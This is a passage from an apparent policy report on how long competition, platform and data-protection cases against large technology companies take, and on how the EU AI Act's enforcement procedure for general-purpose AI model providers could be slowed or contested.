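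Microsoft had as much money to spend on lawyers, but its trial judge ruled in under two years. He limited each side to 12 main witnesses and took most of their testimony in writing. Google's advertising case, heard in a Virginia court known for speed, took 19 months less to decide than its search case in Washington. The search case may have been harder, and the pandemic slowed its early stages. But Google could afford the same defence in both, so the gap has more to do with how the courts ran the cases than with Google's litigation capacity.

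Politics mattered too. The government stopped seeking to break up Microsoft in September 2001, a few months after President Bush took office, and settled in November. But the Biden administration continued both the Google search case and the Meta case, which the first Trump administration had filed.

The remedies have disappointed the enforcers. The judge in the search case banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but refused to make it sell Chrome. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others. Vaheesan (2026) complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that two judges have now found that Google broke the law but have not taken away its "competitive weapons". He works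 for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

Google and the government also disagree about what the search order requires. Google says the enforcers want measures that go beyond what the judge had in mind, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. But both sides want the appeals to move quickly and jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.

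### Is slowness the price of being right?

Among the four European cases, the Commission's slower decisions did not fare better in court, as they should have if careful preparation made decisions safer. Courts threw out all of the quickest decision, against Qualcomm, and the entire fine in the slowest, against Intel. The two decisions that largely survived took 39 and 79 months.

The Commission lost its Qualcomm case in the General Court. The court found that the Commission had not kept proper records of its conversations with other companies, and had ignored the fact that Apple had no technical alternative to Qualcomm's chips for most of the devices at issue. A few more months of work could have fixed both problems. The case supports the view that some slowness is worthwhile, because without judicial review, a fine of nearly €1 billion would have rested on a faulty analysis.

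More time would have helped the Commission less in the Intel case. Its decision, which ran to more than 500 pages, treated Intel's rebates as illegal by their nature, as older judgments seemed to allow, and also included an economic analysis. Eight years later the Court of Justice required a proper assessment of the economic evidence, and the General Court then found errors in the Commission's analysis. A regulator cannot fully prepare for a legal test that courts have not yet set. AI regulators are in a similar position, since no court has ruled on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

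Court rulings can also reduce a regulator's work. In the Android judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission did not always have to show what the market would have looked like without Google's conduct, or that the conduct could shut out an equally efficient rival. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, expect the judgment to make abuse easier to prove. They are lawyers at Skadden, which advises companies, so they have no obvious reason to welcome this. Years of litigation over Android may shorten future cases, although the ruling came eight years after the Commission's decision.

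American judges have also overturned a remedy that was ordered too hastily. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but threw out the order to break up the company. The trial judge had ordered the break-up without a hearing on the remedy, and had talked privately to reporters about the case.

Steppe and colleagues calculate that court rulings up to December 2023 had cut the Commission's fines across all industries by 8%, from €40.6 billion to €37.2 billion. The annulled fines on Intel and Qualcomm would account for about three fifths of that reduction. Large technology companies have therefore won back far more in fines than their number would suggest, which gives the Commission good reason to prepare its cases against them with extra care.

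### Does paying first discourage appeals?

Unlike the Irish DPC, the Commission receives either provisional payment or a bank guarantee while a company appeals a fine. A company that chooses a guarantee and loses owes interest at the European Central Bank's main rate plus 1.5 percentage points. On Google's €4.1 billion Android fine, the 1.5 points alone come to about €60 million a year, or nearly €500 million over the appeal.

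Delay therefore earns a company much less in Luxembourg than in Dublin, but it has not kept companies out of court. Of the Commission's 163 prohibition decisions, 98 were challenged. Intel, Qualcomm and Google all sued, Google in both of its cases. The fines in those cases were large enough to be worth contesting on their merits. A finding of abuse also exposes a company to claims from its rivals, because national courts must accept the Commission's finding. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €572 million to two price-comparison companies. A company in this position would appeal even if it paid the fine immediately.

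The payment rule can also cost the public money. If the company wins, the Commission must return the fine with interest at the central bank's rate plus 3.5 percentage points. Intel claimed €593 million in interest on its annulled fine.

Payment rules differ between national competition authorities, which allows a more direct test of their effect on appeals. According to Steppe and colleagues, an appeal suspends the fine in Latvia and Luxembourg, while Italy can collect 90 days after notifying the company of its decision. In Portugal, a company must deposit half the fine to get a suspension. If delaying payment is a major motive for appealing, companies should appeal more often, and drop fewer appeals, in countries where an appeal stops collection.

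### What changed while the cases ran

Companies often changed their conduct long before the final judgment. Google altered its shopping results in September 2017, three months after the European Commission's decision and seven years before it lost its last appeal. It changed its Android contracts in October 2018. In both cases the Commission's order remained binding during the appeal, and Google complied, although its competitors have argued ever since that it did too little.

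IBM acted even sooner, announcing in June 1969, five months after the government sued, that it would sell software separately from its computers. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuit contributed to this decision, but the change helped create an independent software industry more than a decade before the case ended.

Microsoft's European case shows the risk of relying on binding orders alone. In March 2004 the Commission ordered the company to give rivals the technical information they needed to make their products work with Windows. The president of the General Court refused to suspend the order that December, but Microsoft did not comply fully until October 2007, 43 months after the decision. It first supplied documents that the Commission found unusable, then argued about what it could charge for better ones. It was penalized more than €1 billion for the delay. A frontier AI company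 could use similar tactics to delay complying with an order to give evaluators access to a model.

Markets changed while the cases were under way. Steppe and colleagues report that some of the lawyers they interviewed cited Microsoft as a case in which the market, and the company's place in it, had changed by the time of the decision. Netscape, the browser company at the centre of the American case, agreed to sell itself to AOL six months after the government sued. Foundem, the British price-comparison site whose complaint began the Shopping case, shut down in 2016, a year before the decision. Intel won its final ruling in October 2024, and two weeks later Nvidia replaced it in the Dow Jones index of leading American companies. By then AMD had recovered without help from the Commission's fine.

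The government filed the Google search case two years before the release of ChatGPT. When the judge chose a remedy, he had to decide how it should apply to AI chatbots, and he thought competition from them was a reason for restraint. The delay may have improved the remedy by making it fit the market of 2025, but it also gave Google five more years under contracts that the judge found illegal.

Delay probably did the most damage to the government's case in FTC v. Meta. The Federal Trade Commission argued that Meta had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to protect a monopoly in social networking among friends and family. The judge required proof that Meta was still a monopolist, and by the trial in 2025 its apps were competing with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed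 and 5% in Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The FTC is asking the court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

Most of that delay came before the FTC sued, so Meta's lawyers did not cause it. The FTC examined the Instagram purchase in 2012, let it through, and did not sue for another eight years. The court case then took five more. By contrast, the Commission can fine a company for past abuse even after the market has changed, if it acts within the limitation period. But neither system could give competitors back the years in which the conduct might have harmed them, and the EU's Digital Markets Act is partly a response to that problem.

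## Have newer digital laws shortened the time to a decision?

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU adopted in 2022, aims to remove the slowest parts of an antitrust case. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth*, a legal commentary, describes the law's premise as "fast and furious" enforcement. The Commission designates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers", which then have six months to comply with a list of duties, such as not favouring their own services in search results. The Commission can establish a breach without defining a market, proving dominance or demonstrating harm to competition. Under the Act, it "shall endeavour" to reach a decision within 12 months of opening a case.

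The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers how platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to users. It sets no deadline for decisions.

### The first decisions

The DMA's duties took effect on 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened cases against Apple, Meta and Google 18 days later. In April 2025 it fined Apple for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store, and Meta for making Facebook and Instagram users either accept personalised advertising or pay, according to the European Commission's *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). In July 2026 it fined Google twice, once for favouring its own services in Search and once for restricting developers on Google Play, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The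 table, which shows stages in months, also includes the first DSA fine, on the social network X.

| Case | Law | Opened | Opening to preliminary findings | Findings to decision | Total | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, App Store offers | DMA | Mar 2024 | 3 | 10 | 13 | €500m |
| Meta, "consent or pay" | DMA | Mar 2024 | 3 | 10 | 13 | €200m |
| Google, Search and Play | DMA | Mar 2024 | 12 | 16 | 28 | €890m |
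| X, blue checkmarks and transparency | DSA | Dec 2023 | 7 | 17 | 24 | €120m |

The Commission missed its 12-month target in every DMA case here, but it reached decisions much faster than it had under antitrust law. It has pursued Google and Apple for similar conduct under both laws. The Google Shopping antitrust case took 79 months to reach a decision, and the DMA case on Google Search took 28. The antitrust case about Apple's restrictions on music streaming apps took 45 months, from June 2020 to March 2024, and the DMA case took 13. The time fell by roughly two thirds in both comparisons, although the companies were as rich as before and could appeal to the same courts.

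Officials could decide the newer cases faster partly because they had already learned from the older ones how Google displays its results and what Apple's contracts said. Some of the work also moved to the designation stage, which is not counted in the time to a decision. Legislation is also slow. The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, more than three years before the duties took effect.

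9to5Mac's *Apple formally appeals €500 million DMA fine in the EU* reports that Apple changed its App Store rules in the week before it appealed. The Commission had given it 60 days to comply or risk further penalties. In December 2025, about eight months after its fine, Meta announced a version with less personalised advertising, to start in 2026. Both companies appealed in July 2025, and both cases were still pending when the European Commission reported on them in its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The DMA has therefore shortened the time to a decision and to some changes in conduct, but there is no evidence yet that it shortens the time in court.

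### Where the remaining time goes

In all four cases, the longest stage came after the preliminary findings.

The Google Search case is the best documented. The European Commission sent Google four requests for information between May and August 2024, according to its *Case DMA.100193* (2026). Google answered the first in five instalments, the last 15 weeks after the request, and sent its final reply on 9 September. The exchange took four months. Even if Google had answered every question on the day it arrived, the case would have taken about two years.

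There was some progress in the 16 months after the preliminary findings. In March 2025 Google maintained that the measures it had introduced a year earlier were enough. By July 2026 it had started testing new ways to display shopping, hotel and flight results, some of which the Commission called "substantial progress towards compliance". The dates alone don't show whether the Commission was negotiating useful changes or putting off a confrontation.

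Google's search product changed in the meantime. According to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026), the finding does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. Google has proposed how to apply the decision to them, and talks continue.

### Fixed deadlines and soft targets

The DMA also allows the Commission to specify how a gatekeeper must comply with certain duties, and it sets a six-month limit on these proceedings. The Commission opened two such proceedings against Apple on 19 September 2024, about making iPhones work with other companies' devices, and adopted both decisions on 19 March 2025. It opened two more against Google in January 2026 and finished them in July.

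The contrast with the missed 12-month target suggests that a fixed deadline matters, as it does in merger control, where a deal is approved automatically if the Commission misses its deadline. But a specification decision is also easier to reach because it does not establish a breach or impose a fine, so the company has less to defend itself against.

Both companies sued anyway, though Apple adapted its software to comply with its two decisions while challenging them. *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Google announced its appeal on 29 September 2026. Google's decisions require it to share search data with competitors from January 2027 and to open Android to rival AI services from July 2027. Google argues that sharing the data would cause "irreversible harm to user privacy", and it could use the same argument to seek a stay before January.

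### Broad duties under the Digital Services Act

The Commission opened its case against X within four months of the DSA's main duties taking effect for large platforms, and fined the company two years later. The fine covered three fairly concrete failings: misleading blue checkmarks, a poor public archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers seeking data. The Commission left open its investigation into illegal content and disinformation, which rests on a much vaguer duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

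Other DSA cases followed a similar order. Proceedings against TikTok began in February 2024. The Commission accepted commitments on the company's advertising archive in December 2025, but reached preliminary findings on addictive design, a question of systemic risk, only in February 2026. Meta received preliminary findings on researchers' access and on tools for reporting illegal content after about 18 months. The Commission acted first on the duties that were easiest to check, though fear of losing in court could also explain this order. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models also centre on assessing and reducing systemic risk, so they resemble the DSA duties where enforcement has been slower.

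The TikTok Lite case went much faster. The app, a version of TikTok that rewarded people for watching videos, launched in France and Spain in spring 2024. The Commission opened a case in April and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok stopped them within days. In August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made binding TikTok's promise not to bring them back. An AI developer could not give up its main model as easily as TikTok gave up rewards in two countries.

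The DSA team needed two years for the simpler part of the X case. Christoph notes that it had more people than the AI Office and years of experience in competition law.

### Challenges to the rules themselves

Companies can also contest their designation or the fees that the DSA requires large platforms to pay for their own supervision. The table gives the time from the Commission's decision to the General Court's ruling.

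| Company | What it challenged | Decision | Ruling | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, TikTok's owner | DMA designation | Sept 2023 | July 2024 | 10 | Dismissed |
| Zalando | DSA designation | Apr 2023 | Sept 2025 | 28 | Dismissed |
| Amazon | DSA designation | Apr 2023 | Nov 2025 | 31 | Dismissed |
| Apple | DMA designation | Sept 2023 | July 2026 | 34 | Dismissed |
| Meta and TikTok | DSA supervisory fees | Nov 2023 | Sept 2025 | 22 | Fee decisions annulled |

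ByteDance's case was the quickest because the court used its expedited procedure.

These actions delayed compliance very little, because the duties remained binding while the court deliberated. The main exception is Amazon, which in September 2023 won a suspension of its duty to publish an advertising archive. The vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension six months later. Companies with enough lawyers can also contest the regulator's budget, as they did in the fee cases. The General Court found that the Commission had set out its method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act, but kept the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this.

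Apple argued in court that the DMA's duty to make its products work with other companies' products infringes its right to property. The EU General Court refused to consider this argument because the decision designating Apple did not itself apply that duty (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026). After 34 months, Apple still had no ruling on whether the duty was lawful, although it had been bound to comply since March 2024.

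### The British argument over appeals

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allows the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to designate firms with "strategic market status" and write conduct rules for each. Much of the debate in Parliament was about the standard of review. The government's 2023 bill provided for judicial review by a tribunal.

Large technology companies lobbied for full-merits appeals. They argued that a regulator that writes rules for a single company, investigates it and then fines it needs a strong outside check. Consumer groups, news publishers and smaller technology firms defended judicial review because they feared that the richest companies would use a full rehearing to reopen every factual question while their competitors went out of business. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also urged the government not to weaken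 the bill.

In November 2023 the government compromised by letting companies appeal against fines on the merits, while orders to change conduct remained subject only to judicial review. The Lords voted to remove the concession on fines, the Commons restored it, and the bill became law in May 2024. This split makes sense for safety enforcement, because delaying an order does more harm than delaying a fine.

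Parliament had already made a similar choice for the telecoms regulator, Ofcom. In 2017 it replaced appeals on the merits with judicial review, after complaints that the old system was slow and expensive. Comparing Ofcom's decisions before and after the change would be a good test of whether closer review makes a regulator more cautious, because the companies and the industry stayed much the same.

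The Act also limits each designation investigation to nine months, so the CMA's first designations do not test the effect of the appeal rules. The CMA began investigating Google's search business on 14 January 2025 and designated the company on 10 October. It investigated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms from 23 January to 22 October. The CMA met the limit even though, a week after the first investigation began, the government replaced its chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business as part of a drive for economic growth.

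The EU was faster still. Apple notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 that it met the DMA's numerical thresholds, and the Commission designated it a gatekeeper on 5 September. The DMA presumes that a company above those thresholds is a gatekeeper, while the CMA has to investigate whether a firm has market power. Since both regulators met their deadlines, the seven-month difference is probably a fair measure of how much time the simpler legal test saves. However, designation does not establish a breach under either law, and in Britain the CMA must still write the conduct rules afterwards.

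### A time limit for GDPR cases

In November 2025 the Council of the EU adopted a regulation that limits investigations in cross-border GDPR cases to 15 months, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2025). Authorities can extend the limit by up to 12 months in complex cases. The rules apply from April 2027 and only to future cases, so they won't speed up any investigation already open.

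None of the 12 large Irish cases described earlier reached a decision within 15 months, and only three did within 27. These durations include time spent on disputes between national authorities, which can still add time beyond the new limit. A case against a frontier AI company would almost certainly count as complex, so 27 months is the more realistic figure.

Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's data protection commissioners, welcomed the regulation but saw a "question mark" over the effect of its time limits. His office already used about 45% of its staff on complaints, and the number of complaints had risen by half that year. He worried that meeting the limits would take people away from more proactive work. A deadline without extra staff may speed up routine complaints but slow the large investigations that companies are most likely to fight.

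### Trade pressure from Washington

Michigan Public's *The European Union hits Apple and Meta with 700 million euros* (2025) reports that the Apple and Meta decisions were due in March 2025 but slipped as the trade war between the EU and the United States escalated. The Commission issued them about a month late. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google in July 2026 while Washington was preparing new tariffs. The Commission still issued all of these decisions, though trade pressure may have affected their timing.

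It also can't explain why the cases in general took so long. The United States had no comparable reason to protect Chinese-owned platforms, yet the TikTok investigation took two years to reach preliminary findings on addictive design. The DSA case against AliExpress, a shopping site owned by China's Alibaba, took 15 months to produce binding commitments.

Politics may have had more influence on the size of the fines. Google's antitrust fine in the Shopping case was €2.42 billion, while it faces a DMA fine of €460 million for Search. According to Rijo, the DMA fine equals 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, and the legal maximum is 10%. Fear of retaliation could explain the low fines, but so could caution about how judges will interpret a new law. The Commission may also have hoped to avoid lawsuits, but Apple, Meta and X all sued.

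The fine on X drew the strongest American reaction. Later that month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the DSA, from entering the United States. X and its owner, Elon Musk, brought separate actions in the General Court, the first against a DSA enforcement decision. In September 2026 the US government applied to join both cases on their side, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The US government objects that the Commission calculated the fine from the turnover of all Musk's businesses and extended its scrutiny to Musk personally. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that the Commission replied that it had a "solid case" and was ready to defend it.

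If the court admits the United States, the Commission will have to answer a government's arguments about jurisdiction as well as X's. X's litigation capacity would then include a state's support, which estimates based on the company's revenue or legal budget would not capture.

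## How is AI Act enforcement built, and where can a provider contest it?

Like the DMA and the DSA, the AI Act makes the European Commission the direct supervisor of the largest companies. Under *Article 88*, the Commission has exclusive powers over providers of general-purpose AI models and entrusts the work to its AI Office. National authorities can only ask the Commission to use those powers. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did.

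Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

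### The powers over models

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", which the office may hold before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. A provider can't insist on one, but once talks begin, no rule limits how long they last. The Commission's settlement talks with Google in the Shopping case also had no time limit and took almost three years.

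Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information "necessary" to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. A provider remains responsible for a misleading answer even if its lawyers wrote it. Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum time for a reply, so the speed of this stage depends on the deadlines the Commission sets and how readily it extends them.

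It is unclear whether providers had to answer the first requests. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". In antitrust law a company can ignore a simple request without penalty, but Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider that fails to comply with a request under Article 91. A provider that ignored a request could argue that the Commission had labelled it voluntary. But to challenge a request in court, a provider would have to argue that it was binding, because EU judges only hear challenges to acts with binding effects.

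The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model for compliance if the information it has gathered is "insufficient". A provider that has sent thousands of documents can dispute that its information is insufficient. The office can avoid this dispute if the model has systemic risk, because it may also evaluate such a model to investigate that risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel.

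Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, leaves a provider little room to delay the tests. The Commission must issue a decision stating what access it wants and by when. It can demand the same access that the provider's own employees have, including source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It can set a minimum connection speed and make the provider switch off logs that would record the evaluators' work. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a new selection procedure. A provider's complaint that an expert lacks independence is enough to remove the expert only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the point.

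Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then request measures "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for a reduction in risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so a provider that slows the evaluation also delays the safeguard.

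Article 55, which sets out the systemic-risk duties, is missing from the list of duties that the Commission can ask a provider to comply with under Article 93. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission must evaluate its model before using Article 93 to enforce them. The Commission could reply that its power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition. Read literally, the Act would then make it easier to take a model off the market than to require a new safeguard. A court might avoid that odd result by also requiring strong evidence for a withdrawal.

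Requests for measures don't have to go through the procedure for fines. A recital of the Act (reproduced on Springlex) gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. Under that law, an authority normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond, but can act without waiting in urgent cases.

During a structured dialogue about measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph notes that this closely resembles the commitments procedure in antitrust. In antitrust, however, the Commission can fine a company simply for breaking a commitment, as it did with Microsoft over the browser screen. Article 101 of the AI Act does not list a broken commitment among its grounds for a fine. The Commission can reopen the proceedings, but it may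 then have to prove a breach of the Act itself. It could argue that breaking a binding commitment is such a breach, but no court has ruled on this. Until one does, a provider that breaks a commitment might gain a second round of procedure.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access to a model and ignoring a requested measure. A provider therefore faces the same maximum fine for withholding evidence of a serious breach as for the breach itself. The Commission must show that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", and must take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

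The maximum fine depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year", which in antitrust means the year before the decision. If courts interpret Article 101 the same way, delay could be expensive for a fast-growing developer, because tripling its revenue during the case would also triple the maximum fine.

The Commission has no clear power to impose daily penalties on a model provider. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting the amount, and the implementing regulation mentions them in its rules on limitation periods, but neither authorises them. If a provider refuses access or keeps a model on the market against a request, the Commission's main sanction is a fine, and it must issue preliminary findings and hear the provider before imposing one.

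### The procedure for fines

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 entered into force on 10 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute notes, eight days after the Commission's powers took effect. Its rules on proceedings cover only cases that may lead to a fine, except for a power to order interim measures.

| Rule | How it limits delay | How it permits delay |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of proceedings | The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens a case | Nothing limits the time before opening |
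| Reply to preliminary findings | The Commission can allow as little as 21 days and ignore late material | It can also allow much longer |
| 50-page limit | The provider has to be selective | Annexes of evidence do not count |
| Extensions | The provider must give reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission must consider the effect on the case | No limit on their number or length |
| Access to the file | Outside advisers can see unredacted documents, so officials need not redact everything first | The advisers can ask for more within a week |
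| Confidentiality | The Commission can reject claims that a company does not substantiate | A disputed document can need its own decision |
| Limitation period | The Commission loses the power to fine after five years | Each investigative step restarts the period, up to ten years in total |
| Final decision | None | No deadline |

The page limit is less strict than it looks, because a page can hold up to 4,700 characters, which gives a provider roughly 40,000 words before any annexes. The annexes must be purely evidential and proportionate in number and length, and the two sides can dispute whether they are.

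The Commission's evaluation of its antitrust procedure had found access to the file inadequate for digital cases, and the AI Act's rules address this weakness. The provider receives redacted versions of every document that the preliminary findings mention. Its outside advisers see the rest of the file without redactions but can't discuss the secret parts with their client. The provider's engineers, who are likely to understand the evidence best, may therefore never see some of it. This arrangement speeds up the case, but the provider may be able to argue on appeal that it couldn't defend itself fully.

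When the Commission intends to disclose information that a company calls confidential, the company has a week to object. If it does, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the material. Each dispute therefore takes at least two weeks, although officials can handle many at once.

The limitation period lets the Commission leave a case untouched for years, but a company can't escape a fine by litigating until the period runs out. The period begins only when the breach ends. If a provider ends a breach in September 2026, the Commission can fine it until September 2031, and a request for information sent in 2030 would start a new five-year period. A ten-year cap would end the power to fine in September 2036, extended by any time the EU courts spent on a challenge to a Commission decision.

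The AI Act sets no target for the final decision, whereas the DMA sets one of 12 months. If the Commission held the provider to the minimum time limits, the provider's formal rights after the preliminary findings would take up only two or three months. In the first DMA and DSA cases, which followed similar procedural rules, the stage after preliminary findings took 10 to 17 months. The main cause of a slow AI Act case is therefore more likely to be limited staff, the Commission's own caution, or negotiations it chooses to continue than the provider's formal rights of defence.

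### AI systems built on a provider's own model

The AI Act distinguishes a model from the products that companies build on it. For example, the model behind ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI model, while the chatbot is an AI system. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. This supervision also covers AI systems that are part of the very large platforms and search engines regulated under the DSA.

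The European Commission's *Article 75* contains several exceptions for systems built on a provider's own model, including those in products covered by other EU safety laws, in critical infrastructure and in the courts. A company could therefore dispute which authority is in charge before anyone examines its product. When a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

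The AI Office has stronger powers over these systems than over models. Article 75a of the adopted Omnibus text (Council of the European Union, 2026) lets it seek information through a simple request, which a company need not answer, or a binding decision. It can order a company to preserve data. It can also enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff, with help from the police if the company resists.

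Some national laws require a judge's permission for such an inspection. The judge may check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but can't demand the AI Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU courts can rule on whether the decision to inspect was lawful, so a company can't contest the whole decision in a national court first. The power to enter covers only premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States, so remote inspections and orders to provide access probably matter more for them.

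The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* gives the full text on penalties. The AI Office can fine a company for breaking a binding commitment, a power it doesn't clearly have in a model case. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection, ignores a binding request or fails to comply with a decision. For Alphabet, with turnover above €300 billion, the maximum is more than €41 million a day. At that rate, the total would exceed the maximum fine in a model case after about 219 days. The wording could also be read as 5% of annual turnover for each day, so the first company to pay such a penalty will probably contest the calculation.

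The AI Office can also recover the full cost of its enforcement work, including staff, from a company that has broken the rules. This would narrow the gap in resources, but only after the office had won. The company could then challenge the bill, as Meta and TikTok challenged the Commission's DSA fees.

These stronger tools do not apply to the duties that matter most for catastrophic risk, because those duties fall under Article 55, which concerns models. The AI Office could impose daily penalties on a company whose chatbot failed to tell people they were talking to a machine, but it has no clear power to do so if the company refused to let evaluators test whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

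A recital in the Omnibus allows the Commission to use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If a large platform refuses, officials may have to ask for the same documents again.

The detailed procedure for these cases is not yet final. Companies get access to the file under "negotiated disclosure", and the AI Office can set the terms if the two sides disagree (Future of Life Institute, *Article 75d*). The Commission published a draft of the detailed rules on 12 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*, reports that any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limitation period, with the same ten-year cap as in model cases, and that only outside advisers would see the full file.

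The Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the implementing act before the end of the year. It was still a draft on 19 November, the date of the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The institute broadly supports the draft but wants equal treatment of the parties on time limits and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. According to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the consultation on the equivalent rules for models ended on 9 April. The Commission adopted those rules 102 days later, and at the same pace it would adopt the new act in mid-February 2027.

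### Likely grounds for a challenge

A provider can't challenge every step of an enforcement case in court. In 1981 the Court of Justice refused to hear IBM's challenge to the Commission's formal charges, because IBM could raise the same points against the final decision. The same rule should prevent a provider from suing over preliminary findings under the AI Act, the way Meta sued in Ireland over a draft GDPR decision. But decisions that demand access to a model or order the disclosure of a secret are binding, so a provider could challenge them immediately, while the main case continues.

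Scope takes the least work to argue, because a provider that wins on it doesn't have to contest anything else. The exemption for testing before release is already in dispute over the summer's hacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission could open formal investigations into them as early as December. A provider could also argue from release dates. Wilson Sonsini notes that providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that its provider develops further generally counts as the same model. A company could therefore argue that its latest release is an old model with extra training, and that the Commission can't yet enforce the rules against it.

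A provider can also contest definitions, especially whether its model has systemic risk. The Act lets it argue that a model above the computing threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the provider can sue if the Commission disagrees. Challenges to designations under the DMA and the DSA suggest that such a case would take one to three years, and that the duties would normally remain binding in the meantime.

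A provider would naturally object that a demand for model weights, or for the withdrawal of a model, is disproportionate. Companies have made similar arguments against information requests in EU competition cases. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled requests that the Commission had sent to cement makers five years earlier, because they explained their purpose too vaguely. The Commission had already closed the investigation by then. Facebook had less success challenging a 2020 order to hand over internal documents containing certain search terms. It won a temporary suspension for sensitive personal documents until the Commission arranged a safer way to review them, but the General Court dismissed its case in 2023. The AI Office can reduce the risk of such challenges by asking narrow questions and explaining their purpose clearly, which takes some time at the start but much less than a lawsuit.

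The evidence in an AI case will be unusually easy to dispute. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and the provider may have changed the model since the test, so the Commission would need to record which version it tested, with what prompts and how many times. It lost the Qualcomm case partly because it kept poor records of its conversations with other companies. It would also have to persuade judges that a harm that had not yet happened was a "serious and substantiated concern", a phrase no court has interpreted. A provider that had followed the code of practice could argue that it was not negligent. Christoph reports that the Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that sign the code and to send more information requests to those that don't, which would help a signatory make that argument.

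Confidentiality disputes may be minor in substance, but they offer a company its best chance of a stay because disclosure cannot be undone. In 2013 the president of the General Court temporarily stopped the Commission from publishing details that the glassmaker Pilkington considered trade secrets in a cartel decision. A provider could make the same argument against giving outside experts its model weights. The Commission's best answer is that the experts must follow security rules and that it can test the weights on the provider's own computers.

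The EU courts can substitute their own decision only on fines. They can annul a measure under Article 93 or leave it in place. Parliament chose a similar division in Britain.

Most of these arguments exist because the law is new, so they are better evidence that the law is unclear than that regulators fear rich companies. A small provider could raise any of them, though it would probably have to choose one or two.

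### Comparison with the GDPR and antitrust

| | AI Act, models | GDPR, cross-border cases | EU antitrust, Commission cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commission | Lead authority | Commission |
| Role of other authorities | AI Board advises before an evaluation | Can object and force a binding ruling by the Board | Advisory committee gives an opinion |
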